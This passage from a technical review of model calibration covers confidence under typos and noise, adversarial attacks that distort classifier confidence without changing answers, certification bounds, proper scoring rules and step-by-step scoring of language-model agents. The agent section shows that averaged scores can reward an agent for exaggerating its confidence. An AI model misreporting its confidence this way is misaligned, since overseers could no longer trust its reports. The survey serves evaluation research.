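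On one real question with typing errors, the model answered "25%", which was correct, three times and "100%" twice. DisCal lowered its confidence from 0.9995 to 0.385. Zhang and colleagues think this accurately reflects the model's uncertainty, but a confidence near 0.6 would seem more natural, since three of the five answers were right. Apart from this case, they generated the typing errors artificially, at the same 30% rate for training and testing.

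A model that repairs a misspelt question can also be too confident in its answer. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) compared an ordinary language model, which writes one word after another, with a diffusion model, which fills in a whole passage over several rounds. When asked to rewrite corrupted problems, both models restored them about equally well. When the models answered the problems directly, the ordinary model's confidence reflected the need for repair, but the diffusion model's did not.

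Typing errors did less damage in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), an audit of seven "decision models", which choose from a list of options without writing text. Delaunay misspelt up to 20% of the longer words but left negations such as "not" intact, and accuracy fell by 3 to 11 percentage points at the 20% level. Adding an irrelevant sentence, or removing capitals and punctuation, changed accuracy by at most 4 points. Delaunay notes that rare medical terms could become unreadable at 20%, so even this test mixes harmless errors with ones that remove information.

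Delaunay also made changes that cannot affect the right answer. Shuffling the options changed 9.8% of the model Tev1-0.8B's answers. Adding a related question to the same request changed 11.1% of Nimble-9B's answers, while adding a question about whether the text was in English changed only 0.4%.

The software that runs these models returns a "confidence" with each answer, which is the top probability rescaled so that an even split gives zero. With three options, a top probability of 0.896 becomes a confidence of 0.844. Computing ECE from this number would make a perfectly calibrated model appear underconfident.

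### Confident errors that do not move

These methods can catch an error only if the model's answer or confidence changes when the input does. Someone who was wrongly taught that "kichwa" means "tail" will give that answer however we word the question. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) calls this pattern in models stable miscalibration and tests for it with 532 yes-or-no questions from 11 subject areas.

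GPT-4.1-mini answered each question under three sets of instructions. The first forced it to answer, the second let it abstain, and the third also asked it to criticize its own reasoning first. When forced to answer, it was right 63.9% of the time, and 21.1% of all its answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Okutomi found almost no rank correlation (−0.04) between how much confidence in an area varied across instructions and how much self-criticism reduced the model's squared error there. The rate of confident errors had a correlation of 0.71 with that reduction, but computing the rate requires the right answers. Adding the variation in confidence to it did not change the correlation.

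Okutomi also tested whether noise moves a model's internal states further on questions that drew confident errors. He took 40 questions that GPT-4.1-mini had answered confidently and wrongly, and 40 that it had answered confidently and correctly. He then added slight noise to the numerical form of the text in three open models and measured how far their internal states moved. The two groups barely differed. The largest gap was 0.13 standard deviations, and the confidence intervals all included zero. Asking the models to criticize themselves made their internal states less sensitive to the noise but did not separate the errors from the correct answers.

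This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that confident errors are stable. With only 11 subject areas, the 95% interval for the correlation of −0.04 runs from −0.65 to 0.64, so a strong relationship in either direction remains possible. With 40 questions per group, a difference in fragility of about half a standard deviation is also possible. The groups were based on GPT-4.1-mini's answers, so the open models may not have been confident, or even wrong, on the same questions. Okutomi selected the questions himself and acknowledges that errors in the labels could affect the results.

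The findings also do not directly contradict those of Tao and colleagues or Jawad and Caragea, who measured whether answers change, not how far internal states move. Wrong answers can be easier to overturn on average even if many survive every challenge. In Jawad and Caragea's tests on Qwen3 8B, AUROC after correction was between 0.64 and 0.78, so many wrong answers still had higher confidence than right ones.

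## Worst-case calibration under small perturbations

An attacker who picks the most harmful change for a particular model can alter its answer with a far smaller change than random noise would need. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) quantify the difference in *Robustness of classifiers*, measuring a change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values. If the boundary between two classes is nearly flat close to the input, random noise alters the answer only when it is about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest change that would, where d is the number of input values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is about 390.

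The same reasoning applies to confidence. If confidence rises steadily in one direction, almost all of a random change points in other directions and has no effect. A model's confidence can therefore hold steady under random noise but collapse under a chosen change hundreds of times smaller. Fawzi and colleagues show that even an attacker limited to a random 1% of the directions needs a change only about ten times the minimum size.

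### Attacks that leave every answer unchanged

Accuracy depends only on which class comes out on top. With K classes, the winning probability can be anything from just above 1/K to 1, so an attacker can move confidence a long way without changing any answer. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested attacks that lower confidence, raise it or randomize it, and a combined attack that lowers it on right answers and raises it on wrong ones. At its limit, the combined attack leaves a gap of 1 − 1/K on every right answer and a gap of 1 on every wrong one. With accuracy q, ECE would then be

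$$q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

or 0.99 for a network that is right 88% of the time on 100 classes. The attacks did not get that far, but they did a great deal of damage. The table covers CIFAR-100, pictures of objects (Caltech-101) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) for each.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after the combined attack | ECE after raising confidence |
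|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.124 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 0.935 | 0.064 | 0.616 | 0.043 |
| Caltech-101, ResNet | 0.966 | 0.035 | 0.397 | 0.028 |
| Caltech-101, ViT | 0.961 | 0.137 | 0.415 | 0.081 |
| GTSRB, ResNet | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.419 | 0.029 |
| GTSRB, ViT | 0.947 | 0.040 | 0.519 | 0.029 |

Accuracy was the same before and after every attack. In four of the six rows, raising confidence lowered ECE because the networks had been underconfident, so someone monitoring both metrics would have seen an improvement. The ViT on CIFAR-100, for example, started with an average confidence of 0.882, about five points below its accuracy, and ended at 0.974, about four points above it.

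Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. For ResNet predictions on CIFAR-100 with a confidence near 0.90, lowering confidence by ten points took an average of 8.5 queries to the network, while raising it to 0.99 took 36.5. Softmax accounts for at least part of the difference, because 0.90 is about three times as far from 0.99 as from 0.80 in the log-odds of the top class.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, ran similar attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to see. ECE rose from 0.037 to 0.252 when the attack lowered confidence in every answer, and to 0.472 when it used the true labels to treat right and wrong answers differently. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked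 images, kept the worst ECE under attack to 0.135. But it raised ECE on clean images, from 0.037 to 0.090 on ImageNet and from 0.031 to 0.207 on CIFAR-10.

Corrections fitted after training offered little protection. With temperature scaling, Obadinma and colleagues' ResNet had an ECE of 0.034 on clean CIFAR-100 images and 0.643 after the combined attack. Their own correction, compression scaling, reduced the ECE after the attack to 0.218 by mapping low confidences to high ones. This works because the networks were accurate, so most low confidences under attack were too low. On blurred images, low confidence is often justified, and the same correction would probably make the network overconfident.

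Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, found the same problem beyond images, in graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network, such as accounts linked by payments. They point out that a developer who saw accuracy fall would retrain or withdraw the model, but would get no such warning if only confidence were wrong. They also argue that models are more vulnerable when they are more accurate or have more classes. This fits a simple calculation showing that attacks that lower confidence can raise ECE to as much as q − 1/K, where q is accuracy and K is the number of classes. Language models that state their confidence in words are vulnerable too, although Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that attacks on stated confidence often change the answer as well.

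### From a limit on confidence to a limit on calibration error

A failed attack does not prove that a model is safe, because a better attack might succeed. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee covering every change up to a given length R, called the radius. Emde and colleagues build a certificate for calibration.

They begin by replacing the classifier with a smoothed version, which adds random noise of strength σ to the input many times and averages the outputs. Averaging prevents sudden jumps, so earlier work could prove how far a change of length R can move the smoothed confidence z:

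$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z) - \tfrac{R}{\sigma}\right) \;\le\; z(x + \delta) \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z) + \tfrac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here δ is the change and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For a confidence of 0.82 and a radius of 0.25, the limits are 0.47 and 0.97 if σ is 0.25, and 0.75 and 0.88 if σ is 1. A larger σ gives tighter limits, but the heavier noise also hides detail the classifier needs. A similar result certifies that the label stays the same, and Emde and colleagues keep only the predictions certified this way. The guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier, not the original one.

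The remaining step is to find the largest calibration error that these limits allow. For example, a bin might hold 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.82, of which 80 are right. If each confidence can move by at most 0.10, the predicted labels stay fixed, because another class can overtake the top one only where the top probability is 0.5 or less, and in this bin it cannot fall below 0.72.

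| Change to the confidences | Average confidence | Gap, keeping the 100 together | ECE after sorting into ten bins again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All fall by 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| All rise by 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Right answers fall, wrong answers rise | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.41 |

If we keep the 100 predictions together, the gap can be at most 0.12, the original gap plus the largest possible movement. But ECE bins predictions by their new confidence. In the bottom row, the 80 right answers fall into one bin at 0.72, a gap of 0.28, and the 20 wrong answers fall into another at 0.92, a gap of 0.92. The weighted average is 0.41. The 0.12 limit on the original group therefore doesn't bound the ECE that an evaluator would compute after the attack. An attacker has to know which answers are wrong to do this much damage, which is why true labels made the ImageNet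 attack almost twice as harmful.

Emde and colleagues allow predictions to change bins. This makes the maximum hard to compute because ECE jumps whenever a prediction crosses a bin edge. They use a solver to search for the worst combination of bins and confidences. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 models trained on attacked images, before and after further training on attacks against calibration.

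| Radius | Share of images certifiably right | Worst ECE found | Worst ECE found after further training | Proven ceiling before further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.29 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 | 0.54 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 | 0.60 |

The solver's figures are not strict guarantees, because a better search might find higher values. The choice of search matters, since gradient ascent gave values up to 0.2 lower. The figures may also be too high, because the calculation lets every confidence reach its limit, which may be impossible with any real change to the image.

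The last column comes from an exact formula in the same work for the worst possible Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome). ECE can never exceed the square root of that score. At the two larger radii, this upper bound is close to what the solver found, so the uncertainty about the search hardly matters. At a radius of 0.05, the bound is nearly three times what the solver found.

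These limits are weak even at small radii. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by only about 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, yet the solver found an ECE of 0.49. The figures cover only predictions with a certified label, so the worst-case ECE needs to be reported with the share of inputs it describes, as with the robot that labelled 1% of its surroundings.

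### CalCErt and medical images

Smoothing requires a classifier that copes with noise, and usually special training. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) is a method for certifying an existing classifier as it stands. It bounds the gap in each bin by adding three terms:

$$\text{gap under attack} \;\le\; \text{gap on clean data} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}} \;+\; L R$$

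The middle term accounts for chance variation in a bin of m predictions, with an error rate α of 0.05. In the last term, L is a local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast confidence can change with distance from the input. For our bin, a radius of 0.1 and an L of 1 give the same movement of 0.10 as before. With 100 predictions, the chance term is 0.136, so the bound is 0.02 + 0.136 + 0.10 = 0.256. With 1,000 predictions, the bound falls to 0.163.

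The bound assumes that predictions stay in their bin, so Fillioux and colleagues count only those at least LR from both edges. In our example LR is 0.10, so a bin must be more than 0.20 wide to contain any such predictions. With the usual ten bins, none would count.

The chance term also doesn't account for changes in accuracy when an attack flips labels, because it covers only the difference between a sample and the population it came from. A valid limit on confidence would rule out such flips in bins well above 0.5, as in our example, but nothing in the formula rules them out in lower bins. Fillioux and colleagues do say that their certificates guarantee nothing about accuracy under attack.

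They tested the method on 11 medical datasets, including blood cells, skin lesions and retinal photographs, with three sizes of vision transformer and a ResNet-18. They computed the bounds on validation images and checked them on test images altered with random noise or one of four standard attacks within a radius of 0.1. On the eight datasets whose validation and test images were alike, the bounds held for 90% to 99% of bins. When they instead used the calibration error measured on attacked validation images as the bound, it held for fewer than half of the bins, even when the test used the same attack.

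Coverage was much lower on the three other datasets, which show abdominal organs in CT scans. With the ResNet-18, it was 57% under random noise and 23% under two of the attacks. This is expected because the clean gap and the chance term both rely on new images coming from the same source as the old ones.

High coverage is easy to get with a loose bound. For the two smaller transformers on the eight matched datasets, the bounds were on average 0.32 to 0.50 away from the actual gaps. A bin with a true gap of 0.05 might get a bound of around 0.45, which would not help a doctor decide whether to trust a confidence of 0.9. The experiments don't include a comparison with a fixed bound, such as 0.5 for every bin, which might have done about as well.

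### Can an estimated constant support a guarantee?

CalCErt estimates L by the slope of the confidence at the input. The exact L for a region is the steepest slope anywhere in it (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). The slope at one point can be much lower. This is to be expected when a neural network is very confident, because softmax flattens out near 1.

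Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.99, and its score (the difference between the two logits) can change by 40 per unit of distance. The slope of the confidence at that point is 0.99 × 0.01 × 40, or about 0.4. Multiplying this slope by a radius of 0.1 gives an estimated limit of 0.04 on the change in confidence. But within that radius the score can fall by 4, from 4.6 to 0.6, which lowers confidence to 0.64. This drop of 0.35 is almost nine times the estimated limit.

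Using the steepest slope in the region, about 9.2 at the far end, would give a valid but loose limit of about 0.92. The usual difficulty with Lipschitz constants is that one that is easy to compute and looks tight may be wrong, and a correct one can be so large that the limit is nearly useless.

CalCErt's bounds are therefore sensible estimates and should not be called "certified". Fillioux and colleagues describe the constant as a first-order approximation and their work as exploratory, but they still present the result as a guarantee. They also replaced each bin's chance term with one overall value because some bins held very few images. That shared value may be far smaller than the allowance of 0.43 that a bin with 10 predictions needs.

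With an error rate of 0.05, a valid bound should hold in at least about 95% of bins. In the paper's own experiments, the bound held in only 90% or 91% of bins for the smaller transformers under three of the four attacks. Random variation in the test images may explain some of the failures. But all four attacks were standard ones for changing the predicted label, and the experiments did not include an attack designed to distort calibration, which would be a harder test.

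Valid local constants exist for small networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) describes how to compute proven limits on how fast a network's raw scores can change within a stated radius. On handwritten digits, these limits certified that the label stays the same over distances 6.14 times as large, on average, as a trivial bound did. They could also bound changes in confidence. Luo and colleagues prove that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of ½, where earlier literature had given 1, so every probability can change at most half as fast as the limit on the scores. Fillioux and colleagues used the slope at a point instead because they consider the tighter methods impractical for modern architectures.

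### Ordinary noise and easily attacked inputs

A worst-case bound applies to every change within its radius, so in principle it covers ordinary noise too, but ordinary noise is much larger than the radius. In a 28 by 28 colour picture with values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value by about half a step on the 0 to 255 scale is enough to reach a radius of 0.1. Sensor noise that moved each value by 5 steps would have a Euclidean length of about 0.95. Blur and fog usually change a picture more than that.

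Random noise within the certified radius is mostly harmless. If an attacker can move a confidence by 0.10 in a 224 by 224 picture, random noise of the same length will typically move it by about 0.10/390, or less than 0.0003. A certificate at these radii is therefore useful against an attacker but adds little for someone worried about a dirty lens. The tests on corrupted data and the stability measures described earlier are more relevant there, although they guarantee nothing.

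Vulnerability to attack is, however, indirectly connected to ordinary calibration. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest change to each clean test image that would alter a network's prediction, then sorted the images into ten equal groups by the size of that change. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the networks were generally most overconfident on the images easiest to attack. On the most robust images, ECE was close to zero. The main exception was the easiest-to-attack group on ImageNet, which was fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet's larger training set reduced overfitting.

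Across five networks that differed only in their random starting point, the predicted probabilities also varied much more on the fragile images than on robust ones. Such variation within an ensemble is usually interpreted as epistemic uncertainty, which would be highest on the fragile images. Fragility could also flag doubtful predictions on unlabelled data, because finding the smallest change to an image that alters a network's answer does not require knowing the right answer.

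Fragile images may be linked to overconfidence partly because they lie near a class boundary, where confidence is usually lower and a network has more room to be overconfident than at 0.99. A training experiment by Qin and colleagues suggests that this is not the whole explanation. They used label smoothing, which softens the training labels, and adjusted the amount separately for each of ten fragility groups. The comparison method adjusts a single amount for all images. Figures are ECE, and the corrupted images are those of Hendrycks and Dietterich or a CIFAR-10 version of them.

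| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0.025 | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Softened equally for all images | 0.012 | 0.096 | 0.080 |
| Softened by fragility | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0.069 |
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 0.009 | 0.065 | 0.042 |

Grouping by fragility helped in every column, including on corruptions absent from training. (The clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 figures come from different architectures.) An ordinary ensemble did as well on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and clearly better on ImageNet, but it took five times as much compute to run as one network. The best results on corrupted images, 0.044 and 0.040, came from an ensemble whose members trained on labels softened according to fragility. The amount of softening was chosen based on the calibration of the members' averaged prediction. Softening the labels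 separately for each member worked less well, and on ImageNet it raised the ensemble's ECE from 0.042 to 0.051.

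## Scoring rules and decision-based measures as replacements

A model can get an ECE of 0 by always reporting the base rate (for a disease, the share of patients who have it). Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, therefore conclude that nobody should judge a finished model by its calibration. They argue that good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good decisions, since a somewhat miscalibrated model can be far more useful than one that always reports the base rate. Reporting accuracy next to ECE doesn't solve the problem, because if one model has the lower ECE and the other makes fewer errors, it is still unclear which to use.

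They recommend proper scoring rules instead. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the chance is p gets the best expected score by reporting p, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score (mean squared error) and logarithmic loss are both strictly proper. If the chance of rain is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while reporting 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.25. ECE is not strictly proper. In world B, where half the coins land heads 10% of the time and half 90%, someone who knows each coin's bias gets an ECE of 0 either by reporting it or by always saying 0.5.

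The classifier in the worked example had an ECE of 0.042, which fell to 0 when it reported a confidence of 0.818 for every answer. Its Brier score, computed on its confidence, rose from 0.127 to 0.149, so the Brier score correctly ranks the original classifier as better.

In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) tried the same trick on an ImageNet vision transformer. They measured the model's accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as its confidence on each of 40,000 others.

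| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.851 | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.654 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.851 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.568 |
| Same confidence for every picture | 0.851 | 0.002 | 0.275 | 1.447 |

Anyone who looked only at accuracy and ECE, as many calibration papers do, would choose the bottom row. The log loss overstates the harm, though, because Chidambaram and Ge spread the remaining 15% of probability evenly over the other 999 classes. Whenever the top answer was wrong, the true class had a probability of about 0.00015, and those cases account for about 1.31 of the 1.447 log loss.

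*RCProb* (2026) provides a less contrived example. It compares methods for turning ensembles of decision trees into simpler models. The method with the lowest ECE, DFT, had an average confidence of 0.723 and an accuracy of 0.717. The RCProb method was overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.910 and an accuracy of 0.861, but its Brier scores and log loss were much better than DFT's.

### Deriving the three parts of the Brier score

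Let S be the prediction for an input, Q the true probability, and C the average true probability among all inputs with the same prediction. The outcome Y is 1 with probability Q, so the expected squared error for one input is

$$Q(1-S)^2 + (1-Q)S^2 = (S-Q)^2 + Q(1-Q)$$

The term Q(1 − Q) is the variance of the outcome, which remains even if the model predicts Q exactly. To split the other term, write S − Q as (S − C) + (C − Q) and square it. The cross term, 2(S − C)(C − Q), averages to zero within each group, because S and C are constant there and C is the average of Q. Over all inputs, this leaves

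$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{noise}}$$

*Classifier Calibration* (2021) credits DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) with showing that proper scoring rules in general split into a calibration part and a remainder. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use Kull and Flach's three-part decomposition and call the sum of calibration error and grouping loss the epistemic loss.

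*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) extends the derivation to every proper score and shows that adjusting a model's confidence after training can reduce only the calibration error. Reducing grouping loss requires a model that keeps more of the information in its input, and reducing the noise requires better inputs.

They illustrate this with an example identical to world B:

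| World and model | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fair coins), always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B (biased coins), always 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| B, each coin's own probability | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In world B, the constant model's Brier score includes the error from epistemic uncertainty, which ECE leaves out. But an evaluator sees only the total score of 0.25, which is the same in world A.

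### What a rival model adds

In world B, a model that can distinguish the coins scores 0.09, which is 0.16 lower than the constant model's score. No model can have an expected score below the noise, so the difference must come from calibration error or grouping loss in the constant model. A hundred tosses would be enough to establish the difference, because its standard error would be about 0.024. In world A, no model could have an expected score below 0.25.

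Failing to find a better rival proves much less, since perhaps nobody has yet noticed that copper coins behave differently from silver ones. The rival must also use the same inputs as the constant model. If only the rival receives information about the coins, then Q is 0.5 for every coin given the constant model's inputs, and the 0.16 counts as noise that better inputs would remove.

The Brier score also ranks the earlier coin models correctly, which ECE did not. The models that predicted heads from a coin's metal or its size each had an ECE of 0, and their average had an ECE of 0.1, although the average is closer to the true probabilities than either model. The average has a better Brier score, 0.19 against 0.21 for each model. Recalibrating the average would reduce its Brier score to 0.17, the lowest possible.

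### Putting a cost on errors

Neither ECE nor the Brier score accounts for how harmful a particular mistake is. Suppose that missing a disease is four times as harmful as treating a healthy patient. A doctor who wants to minimize expected harm should then treat anyone with a risk above 0.2. In general, the threshold is c, the harm of an unnecessary treatment divided by the sum of the two harms.

Every choice of c gives a way of scoring a model, namely the average cost of the decisions it leads to. If nobody knows c, we can average over all its values, and the weights determine which familiar score comes out. Equal weights give the Brier score. For example, a sick patient with a predicted risk of f goes untreated whenever c is at least f, at a cost of 1 − c, and with a weight of 2 this adds up to

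$$2\int_f^1 (1-c)\,dc = (1-f)^2$$

Weights of 1/(c(1 − c)) give logarithmic loss, and putting all the weight on c = 0.5 gives the error rate.

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, call a measure decision-aligned if it always ranks models in the same order as their average loss under some set of weights. They prove that no such weights exist for ECE or MCE in treat-or-don't-treat decisions, because the effect of changing one prediction depends on the other predictions.

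Suppose a bin contains one sick patient and one healthy patient, both with a predicted risk of 0.50. Raising the sick patient's predicted risk to 0.55 can only improve decisions, but it raises ECE from 0 to 0.025 because the average prediction moves away from the observed frequency. If the healthy patient's predicted risk had been 0.40, the same change would have lowered ECE from 0.05 to 0.025.

Schneider and colleagues also object to the usual proper scores. Logarithmic loss puts enormous weight on cases where one kind of error does almost no harm. The Brier score treats every ratio of harm between the two kinds of error as equally likely, although a missed disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. They call both weightings "pathological", which seems too strong for equal weights when nobody knows how harmful each error is. Their own prior-weighted utility metrics let the evaluator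 choose plausible weights for each kind of decision.

In tests on benchmark datasets, these metrics unsurprisingly agreed best with the decisions they were built for. A harder test involved a wind farm that sells electricity a day ahead and bids only when its forecast is certain enough. Schneider and colleagues compared each measure's ranking of the forecasting models with the ranking by profit.

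| Measure | Median rank correlation with profit | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-weighted utility (both versions) | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38, and −0.11 to 0.42 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| Logarithmic loss | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| ECE | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| MCE | −0.24 | −0.56 to 0.16 |

A correlation of 0.16 means that about 58% of pairs of models were ranked correctly, compared with 50% by chance. The new metrics did best, but someone who used them to choose a forecasting model would still often have picked the less profitable one. Schneider and colleagues consider only models that give a single distribution per input, so they do not test whether the members of an ensemble disagree by the right amount.

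### Accepting or rejecting an answer

Many systems give an answer with a confidence, and the user decides whether to accept the answer. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) scores the answer and the confidence together. An accepted answer has a loss of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. A rejected answer has a loss of γ, which could represent the price of asking an expert. A user who trusts the confidence q accepts whenever 1 − q is at most γ. ECUAS averages the resulting loss over all values of γ, with weights proportional to $\gamma^{n-1}$, so the evaluator has to choose n.

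When there are many possible answers, the costs for the two lowest values of n are:

| n | Right answer with confidence q | Wrong answer with confidence q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − q | 1 − q − ln(1 − q) |
| 1 | (1 − q)² | 1 + q² |

With n = 1, ECUAS is the error rate plus the Brier score of the confidence. With n = 0, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. As n increases, ECUAS approaches the error rate.

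Including the error rate matters when comparing two systems that give different answers. Estienne and colleagues point out that comparing only the confidence scores is like comparing the systems on different datasets, because each system's scores are judged against its own right and wrong answers.

They tested language models on 455 trivia questions and marked the answers by hand. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results were:

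| Source of confidence | Error rate | ECE | ECUAS, n = 0 | ECUAS, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.213 | 0.121 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.449 | 0.117 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.503 | 0.113 |

Stated confidence scores best on ECE and on ECUAS with n = 1, but worst on ECUAS with n = 0. The model gave fewer than 30 wrong answers, so the n = 0 results probably depend on a handful of wrong answers it was almost certain about. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

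In another test, GPT-2 sorted news articles by topic. Its logarithmic loss was 81% of the loss of a system that always reports the base rates, which suggests that it was useful. But its ECUAS with n = 0 was 100.5% of the base-rate system's, so its raw probabilities were no better than the base rates for deciding which answers to accept or reject. Calibration reduced its ECUAS to 71% of the base-rate system's.

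ECUAS assumes that users take the confidence at face value. Someone who sets a threshold by trial and error on their own data needs only a good ranking, so AUROC or a similar measure may be enough.

### Calibrated Size Ratio

A gap of 0.05 at a confidence of 0.55 means that the model is wrong 50% of the time instead of 45%. The same gap at 0.95 means that it makes twice as many errors as it should. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that ECE treats the two alike, and propose the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR):

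$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{conf}_i}$$

A calibrated model has an expected CSR of 1, and a value above 1 indicates overconfidence. If every prediction in a row of the worked example has that row's average confidence, the classifier makes 42 errors at 0.95, 105 at 0.75 and 35 at 0.55. Its CSR is (840 + 420 + 78)/1,000, or about 1.34, which means a calibrated model would need about 1,340 predictions to make errors like these. Chance gives a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the excess over 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the excess comes from the top row, where the gap is only 0.02, whereas MCE depends entirely on the bottom row.

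Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that ECE can be below 1/N while CSR is arbitrarily large. Suppose a model gets 999 of 1,000 predictions right with confidence close to 1, and gets the other wrong with confidence 0.999999. ECE is about 0.001, but the single error adds 1,000 to CSR. This may be a useful warning, but one mislabelled test image would have the same effect.

CSR can also hide miscalibration, because underconfidence on some predictions can offset overconfidence on others. If half the predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.5 and are always right, CSR is 1 but ECE is 0.30. CSR is also 1 when a classifier gives every prediction a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, so Martin-Maroto and colleagues pair CSR with confidence-weighted accuracy, the share of total confidence that goes to right answers. This is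 0.840 for the classifier in the worked example and 0.818 for the version with constant confidence.

They tested XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on 15 datasets and called a model risky if its CSR was more than one standard deviation above 1. Six models were risky without correction, 11 after isotonic regression, and three after Platt scaling. About two calibrated models in 15 would exceed this low threshold by chance, so the result for Platt scaling is unremarkable. The result for isotonic regression is a cause for concern, because ten of the 15 models had a CSR more than three standard deviations above 1. Isotonic regression can assign a confidence of exactly 1 to any group that happened to contain no errors in the fitting data.

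### Scoring an agent at every step

A language-model agent carries out a task in many steps, such as looking up an order and then changing it. It may need to report its chance of success along the way, so that a person can step in. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define a Trajectory Proper Score, which applies a proper score S to the forecast $F_t$ at each step and compares it with the final outcome Y:

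$$\mathrm{TPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, S(F_t, Y)$$

Higher values are better. The weights $w_t$ are positive and usually larger for early steps. For a three-step task, they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Raghu and colleagues prove that an agent gets the best expected score only by reporting its true chance of success at every step.

Existing measures reduce a series of forecasts to one number, such as the average, before scoring it. Even with the Brier score, this can give dishonest reports a better score than honest ones. Suppose an agent's chance of success is 0.5 at the first step and either 0.8 or 0.2 at the second. Honest reports average 0.65 or 0.35 and give an expected Brier score of 0.183. If the agent exaggerates its second report to 1 or 0, the averages become 0.75 or 0.25 and the expected score improves to 0.163.

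In the main experiment, Gemma 4 31B attempted 201 customer-service tasks from Tau2-Bench, and its stated confidence was nearly always 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Platt scaling changed AUROC by only 0.01 but improved the logarithmic version of TPS by 5.67. Before scaling, the forecasts scored far worse than always predicting the base rate, and afterwards they scored only 0.008 better. The stated confidence therefore contained almost no information about which tasks would succeed. The 5.67 figure should not be taken too literally, because logarithmic loss is infinite for a failure at confidence 1.00, so the figure depends on how the evaluator caps the loss.

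Raghu and colleagues also score runs that hit a step limit before the outcome is known. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, this happened in 145 of the 308 runs they analysed. These unfinished runs were three times as long as the finished ones, but the agent was about equally confident in both. Discarding the unfinished runs would have hidden this. Counting them as failures raised the average score from −0.816 to −0.657, but only because the scoring changed, not because the forecasts improved. All the experiments used one model and one way of running it.

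TPS uses only one outcome per run. But an agent can often restart from the same point, and repeated runs from there would give the same kind of information as two tosses of one coin.

### When grouping loss leads to worse decisions

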